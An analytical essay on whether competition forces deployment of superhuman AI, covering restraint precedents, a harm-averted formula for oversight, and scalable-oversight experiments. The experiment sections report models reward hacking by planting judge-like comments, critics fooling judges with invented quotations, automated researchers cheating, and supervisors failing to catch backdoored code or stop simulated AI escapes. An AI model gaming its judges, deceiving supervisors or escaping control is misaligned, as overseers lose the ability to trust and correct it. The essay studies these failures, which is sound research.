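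Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite opinion polls, the statements and open letters of 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI that October. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less consistent than they suggest. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to examine their choice of evidence closely.

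Competing companies might restrain themselves even without a government or a shared concern for humanity. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

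At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour. At high risk, the firms do not both race forever, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. In between, either pattern can last. Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If the firms start level with safety research and keep to its pace, their profits grow by 5% a year. They do better by keeping to that pace together than by racing together if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 5% a year. If the firms also cared about harm to other people, they would slow down at lower risk.

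Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research favours restraint, but even very fast safety research does not always rule out a race. They also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their internal systems, because a firm that cheats can build a long lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that races are more dangerous when teams know more. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot respond to what they learn, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can. Parties to an agreement to hold back would be more like those firms, since they could resume work if they caught each other cheating.

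These models give conditions under which actors would race, but none shows that a race is inevitable. Most of the conditions are beliefs, which can change. However, all of the models fix the number of players in advance, so they leave out the more troubling possibility that somebody outside the agreement builds the system.

### Selection by rivalry

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, uses the term "military–economic adaptationism" for his theory of why societies end up with powerful technologies whether or not they want them. In an interview released by 80,000 Hours in February 2025, he cited an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one gains an advantage by adopting it, the others eventually have to adopt it too or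 lose their resources to that group.

In this theory, nobody has to want the result, and people may not notice the pressure for long periods. Dafoe compares the process to aircraft design. Engineers use wind tunnels to discard bad wing designs before they cause a crash. Similarly, governments and companies imagine losing to a rival and change course before it happens. This makes the theory hard to test, because a leader who adopts a technology out of ambition behaves much like one who correctly foresees defeat without it.

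Dafoe's clearest case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought gun-making under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. (Dafoe overstates the result when he says that Japan lost the technology, since some guns remained in use.) The arrangement lasted about 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Within about 15 years the old order had fallen, and Japan set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

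Japan could hold back for as long as no stronger power was both able and willing to cross the sea and make it change course. The case is evidence that a society can refuse a powerful technology for a very long time, and that its refusal can end abruptly when others have not refused. It is a poor guide to what happens when all the strong powers refuse together, because selection works against those who refuse only if somebody else adopts the technology.

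Dafoe drew a similar conclusion about AI, telling 80,000 Hours that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could limit AI deployment to what was safe, even if alignment were only partly solved. He also accepted that military competition has declined greatly in modern times, although fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics.

The theory has another limit. Selection favours technologies that strengthen the groups that adopt them, so adopting a superhuman system that is likely to escape its owner's control is not an advantage. But selection corrects a mistake only if other groups survive it, and after a global catastrophe there might be none left. Competition could therefore push the world into adopting a technology that harms every competitor.

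The best argument for collective forcing combines Dafoe's theory with falling computing costs. Today a handful of companies can build the strongest systems, so an agreement needs few members. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An agreement among three companies might hold for a year or two and then fail because a university, a criminal group or a small state could do the same work.

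This forecast depends on hardware and algorithms continuing to improve at their present rate. An agreement that slowed the leading developers would probably slow some of that improvement, since they do much of the research. The forecast also covers only workloads that are possible today, and nobody knows what the first system of a new kind would cost. Still, because costs are falling, mutual restraint is probably easier to start than to sustain, and the agreement's members would over time have to recruit new ones or find some other way to limit access.

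### Technologies that people held back

Governments and scientists have successfully limited several powerful technologies, so competition doesn't always prevent restraint. Whether these cases are good precedents for AI depends on how much people gave up and how easily others could detect cheating.

| What people held back from | What they gave up | How easily others could see cheating |
|---|---|---|
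| Cloning a human being | Little, since most infertile couples have other options | A clinic could hide the attempt, but a genetic test would identify a clone |
| Editing the genes of embryos that become children | Little so far, since screening embryos avoids many of the same diseases | Poorly, since a small team can do the work |
| Biological weapons | Little for states with nuclear weapons, more for others | Very poorly, since the same equipment makes vaccines |
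| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Little, since states could test underground | Easily, since fallout crosses borders |

Human cloning looks like the clearest case of successful restraint. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has since confirmed a case. A company called Clonaid announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. However, few doctors would want to try the technique on people anyway, since Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts. Many countries also still allowed research on cloned human embryos, and in 2013 scientists obtained stem cells from them. The restraint covered one use of the technology, for which there was little demand.

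A single defector broke the norm against germline editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on. In 2015 an international summit of scientists called it irresponsible to proceed until the technique was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm survived, partly because he gained nothing that forced others to follow. A company that secretly built a superhuman system might gain enough to force its competitors to do the same.

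The record on biological weapons is worse. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Officials were thus able to deny a huge violation for well over a decade. But the violation did not draw the United States back into an arms race, because the Americans had judged that they could do without such weapons whatever others did.

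The atmospheric test ban of 1963, by contrast, was easy to police. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could detect each other's tests from a distance, and they complied. They also gave up little, because they could go on testing underground, and the arms race continued. Even so, France and China stayed out of the treaty, and it took until 1974 and 1980 respectively for them to stop testing in the atmosphere.

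In these four cases, how much people gave up seems to have mattered more than how easily cheats could be caught. Restraint on cloning has lasted despite weak checks because few people wanted the product. People also tended to give up little because they had a substitute, such as embryo screening or underground testing. However, four cases cannot establish a rule, and a technology that nobody develops tends to look less valuable in hindsight than it did to the people who gave it up.

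Declining AI would mean giving up more than declining human cloning did. Karpf notes that Anthropic has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure is for investors and deserves some scepticism, but no company ever claimed anything like it for human cloning. AI could also bring military and scientific advantages, so governments would be giving something up too.

But the refusal position leaves people free to use AI that they can check, so they give up only the difference in gains between a superhuman system and the best one they can supervise. If a superhuman system would earn a bank $100 million a year and a checkable one would earn it $80 million, refusing costs the bank $20 million. If the checkable system would earn only $10 million, refusing costs $90 million. Nobody yet knows which case is closer for most kinds of work. The gap probably varies a lot between routine programming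 and drug discovery, for example, and it will grow if superhuman systems improve faster than checkable ones.

How easily others could detect cheating depends on whether an agreement covers training, public release or internal use. Training the largest systems takes data centres that are hard to hide, and anyone can see a public release. Internal use is much harder to see, and outsiders may find it nearly impossible to tell whether a company's engineers really read the code they approve. An agreement not to train or release certain systems is therefore easier to police than an agreement not to rely on them without review. Inspectors enforcing the second kind would face much the same difficulty as they did with biological weapons, because the same computers and software serve both permitted and forbidden uses.

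The historical cases refute the claim that rivalry must prevent restraint. But in none of them did competing companies and states jointly give up something as profitable as AI appears to be, for long, under weak inspection. The collective reading of premise 1 therefore remains unproven, but an agreement on AI would have to succeed under harder conditions than any of these did.

### Does calling deployment inevitable make it so?

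Some critics object to the forecast itself. As Dafoe described their view to 80,000 Hours, people who talk as if a particular kind of AI is inevitable deprive citizens of the power to imagine something else. Karpf's rejection of inevitability belongs to the same tradition. A stronger objection is that the forecast helps bring about what it predicts. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers hear that it is about to fail.

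A forecast can have this effect only if people believe it and what they do depends on what they expect others to do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a forecast that everyone will race changes nothing, because both developers would race anyway. In the stag hunt, it can decide the outcome. Suppose each developer thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 1.8 and racing has 1.6, so both hold back. If a respected expert announces that a race is inevitable and each developer lowers that estimate to 40%, the expected payoff is 1.2 for holding back and 1.4 for racing. Both then race, which makes the expert appear to have been right.

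Anyone who makes this charge must therefore accept that deployment was not collectively forced, at least when the forecast was made. Someone who believes it was forced can be accused only of being wrong, not of causing it. Evidence could in principle settle this, but it is hard to get, because a developer that ships after hearing that everyone will ship might have shipped anyway, and the companies that call the race unstoppable often have other reasons to take part.

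Forecasting a race can also make it less likely, because such forecasts usually come with a warning about the danger. In the earlier example, where a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that saw a 15% risk of disaster needed to be 63% sure that its rival would hold back. Suppose it is 70% sure. If a gloomy forecast cuts that to 50%, it will race. But if the same forecast also raises its estimate of the risk to 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure, so it will still hold back. Developers are least likely to hold back if they are told both that a race is coming and that it would be harmless.

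Dafoe replies to the critics that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of what is possible. Otherwise they work on changes where competitive pressure will counteract their efforts. For example, the drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention left out inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated. A plan for AI that assumed developers would keep their promises because the promises were sensible would invite the same result. Someone who takes competitive pressure seriously would ask who gains by cheating, how the others would find out, and what they would do next.

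This is a good reason to describe the pressure accurately, but not to call the outcome inevitable. "Companies will deploy these systems unless they can check that their rivals have stopped" describes the same pressure as "companies will deploy these systems", but it also shows what would have to change. It gives a developer that would prefer to wait a reason to ask its rivals for proof.

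## Would supervision help, or make deployment more likely?

Researchers have to decide whether to work on supervision while companies and governments are still working out whether they can hold back together. According to premise 3, this work reduces harm. The earlier bet in its favour relied on the assumption that the work does not change the chance of deployment, which may be wrong. A bank that would never run a coding agent unchecked might buy one that comes with an AI critic. If the critic misses most of the serious flaws, the bank would have been safer without either.

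### Adding up the two effects

Let *q* be the chance that companies deploy a superhuman system whether or not anyone can supervise it, and *L* the loss to expect if they deploy it unsupervised. Let *s* be the share of that loss that oversight averts, and *d* the amount by which the existence of oversight raises the chance of deployment. The expected loss is *qL* without oversight and (*q* + *d*)(1 − *s*)*L* with it. The difference is the net harm averted:

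*qsL* − *d*(1 − *s*)*L*

Here *qsL* is the harm that oversight prevents in deployments that would have happened anyway, and *d*(1 − *s*)*L* is the harm that remains in the extra deployments. The formula leaves out the benefits of deployment. By this formula, oversight reduces harm overall when *s* is greater than *d* / (*q* + *d*).

| *q* | *d* | *s* | Net harm averted | *s* needed to break even |
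|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.3 | +0.235*L* | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.02*L* | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.02*L* | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.06*L* | 25% |

The chance of deployment cannot exceed 1, so *d* is at most 1 − *q*. Oversight therefore always helps if it averts more than 1 − *q* of the loss. If deployment is 90% likely anyway, averting more than 10% of the loss is enough. Oversight has to avert much more if companies would probably hold back without it, unless it would hardly affect their decision.

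The value of *q* depends on how strongly competition, law and buyers push companies towards deployment, and on the period in question. *L* depends on what work the system does, how widely people use it, and what other safeguards exist. *s* depends on how much harm a method prevents where people use it, and on how much of the deployed work it covers. *d* depends on how many companies, buyers and regulators would otherwise have held back, and on how much the method reassures them, which it may do even if it doesn't work.

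### Experiments with weaker supervisors

Nobody can measure *s* directly on work that people cannot judge, because nobody knows the right answers. Researchers instead use questions whose answers they know, with a non-expert or a weaker AI model as the judge.

Early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model did much better on difficult tasks than either the model or the people alone. In 2023 OpenAI researchers showed that a strong model trained on a weaker model's imperfect answers could outperform the weaker model, which they called weak-to-strong generalization.

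Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to defeat its supervisor. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where a player 400 points weaker than the opponent should win about one game in eleven. From the results they estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against a system 400 points stronger:

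| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate is barely an exception, with a success rate of 51.7%. A judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time, and debate removes only about 3% of that judge's mistakes. A more hopeful finding was that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

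The estimates already assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps that each work 90% of the time would work only 59% of the time. Risk also compounds across generations of AI. If each new generation brought a 10% chance of people permanently losing control, the chance that they had lost it by the seventh would be more than half.

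These figures are not estimates of *s* for ordinary use, because the stronger system was always trying to win. Many harmful errors are unintentional, and those should be easier to catch. The games were also simple. Engels and colleagues note that the hidden code was often obvious to people, and that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

The best training result of 2026 came from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, the judge also read an attack on the solution by a critic, a role played by the model being trained. The critic earned more reward when the judge rejected the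 solution. A third version, for comparison, rewarded the model only for answers that were actually correct.

At its best, the model solved 72.6% of new problems after ordinary training, 74.7% after debate training and 77.3% after training on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between a weak judge and perfect supervision, but it raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which cut the model's errors by 8%.

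Debate was more valuable later in training. Under ordinary training, the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. It began inserting comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 60% of the way through training almost all of its solutions contained them. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop ordinary training, so it might well end up with a model worse than the 72.6% one.

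But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic used invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to such exploitation by default unless developers restrict the players. They have not tested debate training on questions without clear answers.

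People may gain more from debate than weaker AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 decisions from human judges about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, whereas hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer did not help. Weighted votes by several people were the most accurate, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

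The debates removed 28% of individual judges' errors, close to the 30% in the first row of the formula's table. But the judges started out less accurate than guessing, which would have scored 50%, and they were still wrong 42% of the time after the debate. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

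*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why AI judges differ. In tests of five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, a critic helped the weaker judge in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself after the critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

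Other methods work better for some supervisors. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers resolved their disagreement step by step instead of debating. This improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly worse. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that strong models improve when weaker ones criticise their work, and that criticising is easier for a weak supervisor than judging. No method yet works reliably for every kind of supervisor and task.

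### From the laboratory to use

A method that works in an experiment may do nothing for a real product. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude models reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

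Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale, so this result may not generalize to the whole approach. Still, a score of 0.97 on two small models is weak evidence of a high *s* elsewhere.

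Developers also have to adopt the methods. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, although simpler AI reviewers are common in software companies. They also knew of no research on how people could supervise very large volumes of AI output. If a method averts 30% of the harm in the work it covers, but covers only a tenth of the work, *s* is 3%.

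Which safety measures a developer adopts depends on why it cares about safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two situations. In one, a developer shares safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, so it chooses the measures that reduce risk most efficiently. Research that makes oversight more efficient or more effective then raises *s* directly. In the other, the developer is responding to pressure from regulators, staff or the public, and chooses whatever satisfies them. It might prefer an AI monitor that produces impressive reports to a slower one that finds more flaws. Redwood Research expects both situations to occur, and recommends that researchers favour methods that outsiders can check.

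The pace of development affects *s* as well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before a stronger one replaces it. Fierce competition also draws people and computing power away from safety. So the competition that raises *q* may lower *s*, and people who think deployment is nearly certain should not assume that oversight will be as good as in a slower field.

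### Supervision as a way into the market

Some people argue that companies will need alignment research to deploy advanced AI at all. Regulators would not approve a drug that might kill a large share of its patients, and they might also reject an AI system with similar risks. Customers also have little use for an agent that might break the law. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, similarly regard aligning superintelligence as both a safeguard and a requirement for building it responsibly.

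OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra gives this claim some support, because a method that fixed the model's problems in time might have let the company launch it as planned.

But if the claim is true, it undermines premise 1. If companies cannot deploy without convincing oversight, *q* is low and *d* may be large. With *q* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.6, oversight has to avert more than 75% of the loss to reduce harm. No experiment described above comes close to that. A supporter could answer that regulators and customers would demand very strong evidence, so any oversight that satisfied them would have a high *s*. This depends on how well they can judge the evidence, which is difficult when they cannot judge the system's work.

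A supporter could also object that the formula ignores the benefits of deployment. If each deployment brings a benefit *B*, oversight adds *dB* to the total, and the extra deployments are worthwhile when *B* exceeds (1 − *s*)*L*. A drug-discovery system that saves many lives might easily meet this condition. People who hold the refusal position would doubt that anyone can estimate *s* and *L* well enough to apply the condition to a system they cannot check.

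Oversight may also lead companies to deploy riskier systems. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models this effect for a company that can get better performance by accepting more risk. Suppose a coding agent has a 2% chance of causing a serious failure each year, and a new critic cuts this to 1%. The company could keep the risk at 1%, or let the agent change more important programs without review until the risk is back to 2%. Economists call this risk compensation, and seat belts may have a similar effect by encouraging some people to drive faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* argues that competition makes the problem worse in AI, where companies take extra risks to beat their rivals.

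In the model, this can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. Safety research helps most reliably when companies care little about safety, because such companies already push performance as far as they can and have little to gain by taking more risk. Somewhat cautious companies can still improve performance, and may respond to a small safety improvement by taking more risk to do so. Large improvements help in both cases. A breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

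### Whether the assistant is safe

Krueger later added to his post that his main objection to scalable oversight was its circularity, because nobody has shown how to build the first safe assistant. He compared this to a proof by induction without a base case. Such a proof shows that if a statement holds for one number, it holds for the next, but it doesn't prove the statement for any number until someone shows that it holds for the first.

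The simplest tasks in Leike's levels could serve as a base case, since people can judge them without help. But an assistant that behaves well on tasks people can judge may behave differently on tasks they cannot.

A better reply is that people don't always have to trust the assistant. If a critic reports that a program crashes, they can run the program and see. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped only when the judge treated its statements as claims to check. With formal verification, people don't need to trust the proof's author. Kenton and colleagues even instructed both the solver and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. After training, the solver was about as accurate as in an ordinary debate, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than misleading the judge. The judge performed worse, though, and a model that had learned to deceive might be harder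 to correct than one merely instructed to.

This reply covers the flaws an assistant reports but not the ones it leaves out. Supervisors can plant known flaws in a program and count how many the assistant finds, but it might recognise the planted flaws and report only those. So the circularity remains wherever people treat the assistant's silence as evidence of safety.

The problem of supervision may return in another form if AI systems invent the oversight methods. Anthropic's automated researchers tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it set the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Human researchers caught this and disqualified the result. Anthropic warns that future methods could become too strange for people to verify.

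### Capability gains and industry funding

The experiments partly support Krueger's view that oversight research is mostly capability research. Debate training made a model better at mathematics, and the automated researchers were trying to get better performance from a strong model. Better feedback improves the product, which can raise both *q* and *L*.

A commenter on Krueger's post replied that Krueger's own proposal has the same problem, because teaching AI systems to learn from fewer human judgments would also make them more capable. Krueger largely agreed, but still preferred a norm of doing less ambitious things properly.

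Another commenter thought Krueger was trying to restrict the wrong thing. The commenter argued that the danger comes from a system being clever enough to run a company, whether or not anyone puts it in charge of one. If developers kept building cleverer systems and trained them only on results they could measure, the systems might learn to manipulate the measurements. The commenter would rather stop developers from building such systems than discourage research on aligning them. Krueger answered that the two restrictions are compatible, and that a world able to achieve one could probably achieve the other.

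Debate has improved capabilities only slightly so far. It took more training than the ordinary method and added about two percentage points, so a developer interested only in performance would probably spend its money elsewhere. The gain could be much larger for work such as open-ended research, where developers lack reliable feedback. But that is also where people most need oversight, so researchers can't avoid this risk simply by choosing different tasks.

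If oversight is useful to developers, they may pay for it themselves. A third commenter argued that profit-seeking companies will prioritize superhuman training methods as soon as the problem looks solvable, so safety researchers should work on something else. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have indeed produced two of the most notable results of 2026.

This lowers the value of an additional researcher but does not remove it. Suppose industry alone would develop oversight that averts 25% of the loss, and outside researchers raise this to 30% without making deployment any more likely. If *q* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.05, their contribution is 0.05 × 0.95 × *L*, or almost 5% of *L*, which is a lot if *L* is a catastrophe.

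Companies also have more reason to develop oversight that raises customers' approval of a model's work than to look for cases in which their own checks fail. They profit from that approval, but Wen and colleagues showed that it can rise while correctness barely changes. Carro and colleagues, who mostly work at universities and public research institutes, found that debate gave most weak AI judges no comparable benefit. A company that planned to save money by replacing human judges with AI would not welcome that result. Outsiders can probably add the most by testing oversight methods and publishing the failures.

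### Safety work as cover

The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt objected more bluntly in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt argued that nobody can fully understand or predict a superintelligent system, so no safeguard is certain to work, and the system will exploit any remaining gap. If so, safety research mainly lets companies keep building dangerous systems in the belief that somebody will find a solution in time.

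Hunt put this to Leike, who replied that nothing is perfect in the real world and solutions are either good enough or not. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist whose work Hunt relied on, thought safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt suggested the increase was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

In the formula, if the chance of disaster falls from 99% to 98%, *s* is about 1%. With *q* at 0.9, the research reduces harm only if it raises the chance of deployment by less than about 0.9 percentage points. So even Yampolskiy's more hopeful guess gives only a weak case for safety research, unless deployment is almost certain anyway. On Hunt's guess, practically any increase in the chance of deployment would outweigh the benefit.

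But neither figure came from a calculation, and Hunt's case assumes that AI will become superintelligent almost overnight. Hunt suggested that this might already have happened in late 2023 in an OpenAI project called Q*, but it had not. If systems improve over several years instead, imperfect oversight can prevent some harm and reveal faults before stronger systems arrive. Hunt's objection is also much weaker for a coding agent, where catching half of the serious flaws is better than catching none.

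Bad oversight can still be worse than none if it replaces something better. Suppose a hospital's doctors catch 20 of every 100 errors an AI system makes. The hospital buys an AI monitor that catches 10, then lets the doctors stop checking. Patients are exposed to 90 errors instead of 80, so *s* is about −12%. An honest estimate of the monitor's success rate would have prevented this, which is another reason to publish failures.

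Safety research could also weaken the more careful companies. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that without regulation, only cautious developers adopt new safeguards, which slow them down and let reckless developers take the lead. Suppose a cautious and a reckless developer each have half of the market and cause one and two units of harm per unit of use, respectively, for an average of 1.5. A new safeguard cuts the cautious developer's harm to 0.6 but makes its product slower. If the cautious developer's share falls to 45%, the average drops to 1.37, but if it falls to 30%, the average rises to 1.58.

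The essay concedes that the link between caution and slow progress may be its weakest premise. OpenAI remained one of the two leading American companies after adopting its costly new monitoring, so safeguards do not quickly ruin a developer. But any delay they cause could matter more if AI begins to speed up its own development, because a small lead might then grow.

### Losing influence to well-supervised systems

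The previous objections concern whether oversight works. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-authored, argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if each AI system did what its designers wanted.

Their argument starts from the fact that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, whose spending influences what companies produce. Governments need citizens to work and pay taxes, which gives them a reason to keep citizens healthy and listen to them. If AI does most of the work, people lose much of this influence. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and each of these changes makes the others harder to resist.

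If a bank's AI system made sound loans and hid nothing, oversight of that system would find no fault, even if thousands of similar systems had together put most of the bank's customers out of work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to weaken the supervision it seems to make necessary, by penalising companies that keep strict human oversight, perhaps until those companies can no longer compete.

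This adds a loss that oversight of individual systems does not reduce. Call it *M*. Net harm averted then becomes

*qsL* − *d*(1 − *s*)*L* − *dM*

If *q* is 0.9, *s* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.05, oversight still does more good than harm unless *M* is more than 4.7 times *L*. So when deployment is likely anyway, gradual disempowerment is a reason to do other work as well, but not a strong reason to abandon oversight. Gradual disempowerment matters much more if good oversight is what persuades companies and governments to hand over decisions.

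Critics doubt the process would go so far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still own the companies, land and computers, so income would flow to them even if nobody earned wages. It adds that the few people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. The essay considers everyone losing power despite good alignment about ten times less likely than a small group seizing power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted.

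The point about ownership is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it gives little reassurance to people who own almost nothing. Ownership may also become a formality. British governments act in the name of a king who makes few of their decisions, and the owners of a company run by AI might end up in a position like his.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it begins. That is a fair reason to put more urgent dangers first. But waiting works only if people still have enough influence to respond when the problem becomes clear, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that influence.

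## What the argument implies for pauses

People who want AI companies to wait have variously asked for one company to stop, for all of them to stop together, for promises to stop under stated conditions, or for slower progress without a stop. The claim that competition forces deployment counts against each of these proposals only if "forced" is read in a particular way.

| Kind of restraint | Reading that counts against it |
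|---|---|
| One company pauses | Individually forced |
| One company promises to stop if its model becomes dangerous | Individually forced, most of all when the promise falls due |
| Companies promise to stop if their rivals do | Collectively forced |
| All leading developers pause together | Collectively forced |
| One company slows down | Individually forced, though a slower pace costs it less than a stop |
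| A law or treaty slows everyone down | Collectively forced, though cheats gain less than they would from breaking a full stop |

If competition keeps each developer from stopping alone, that is a reason for binding rules on all of them. A shopkeeper who closes on Sundays loses customers to the shops that stay open, perhaps too many to stay in business. If a law closes every shop on Sundays, most of those customers come back on Monday. A developer that truthfully says it can't stop unless its rivals do has given legislators a reason to stop them all. If it also opposes such a law, it needs another argument, such as that foreign companies would ignore the law.

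### How much delay one company can buy

Suppose the leading developer would reach some capability on a certain date, and its closest rival would reach it *g* months later without any help from the leader. If the leader pauses for *P* months, it arrives *P* months late, while the rival arrives when it always would have. The pause therefore delays the capability by at most

min(*P*, *g*)

which means the smaller of the two numbers. The delay is shorter still if the rival speeds up, for instance by hiring the leader's engineers.

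Estimates of *g* vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

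If *g* is three months, a six-month pause by the leader delays the frontier by at most three months and leaves the leader three months behind. Closed rivals may trail the leader by less than three months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

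The result changes if the followers copy the leader. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* mentions American complaints that Chinese companies train their systems on the output of American models, a practice called distillation. A follower that relies on this can draw level with a leader that has stopped, but then has nothing left to copy. Suppose it continues at a fraction *k* of its earlier speed. A capability that lies *L* months of normal work beyond the leader's present level then takes the follower *L*/*k* months instead of *L*, and the delay becomes

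min(*P*, *g* + *L*/*k* − *L*)

The table gives the delay in months for a capability six months beyond the leader's present level.

| Length of the leader's pause | Independent rival, 1 month behind | Independent rival, 3 months behind | Rival 3 months behind that works at half speed with nobody to copy | Rival 3 months behind that can only copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 months | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
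| 6 months | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 months | 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

A pause by the leading developer alone could matter a good deal if the followers depend heavily on that developer. But one independent rival close behind is enough to cancel most of the effect, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do their own research.

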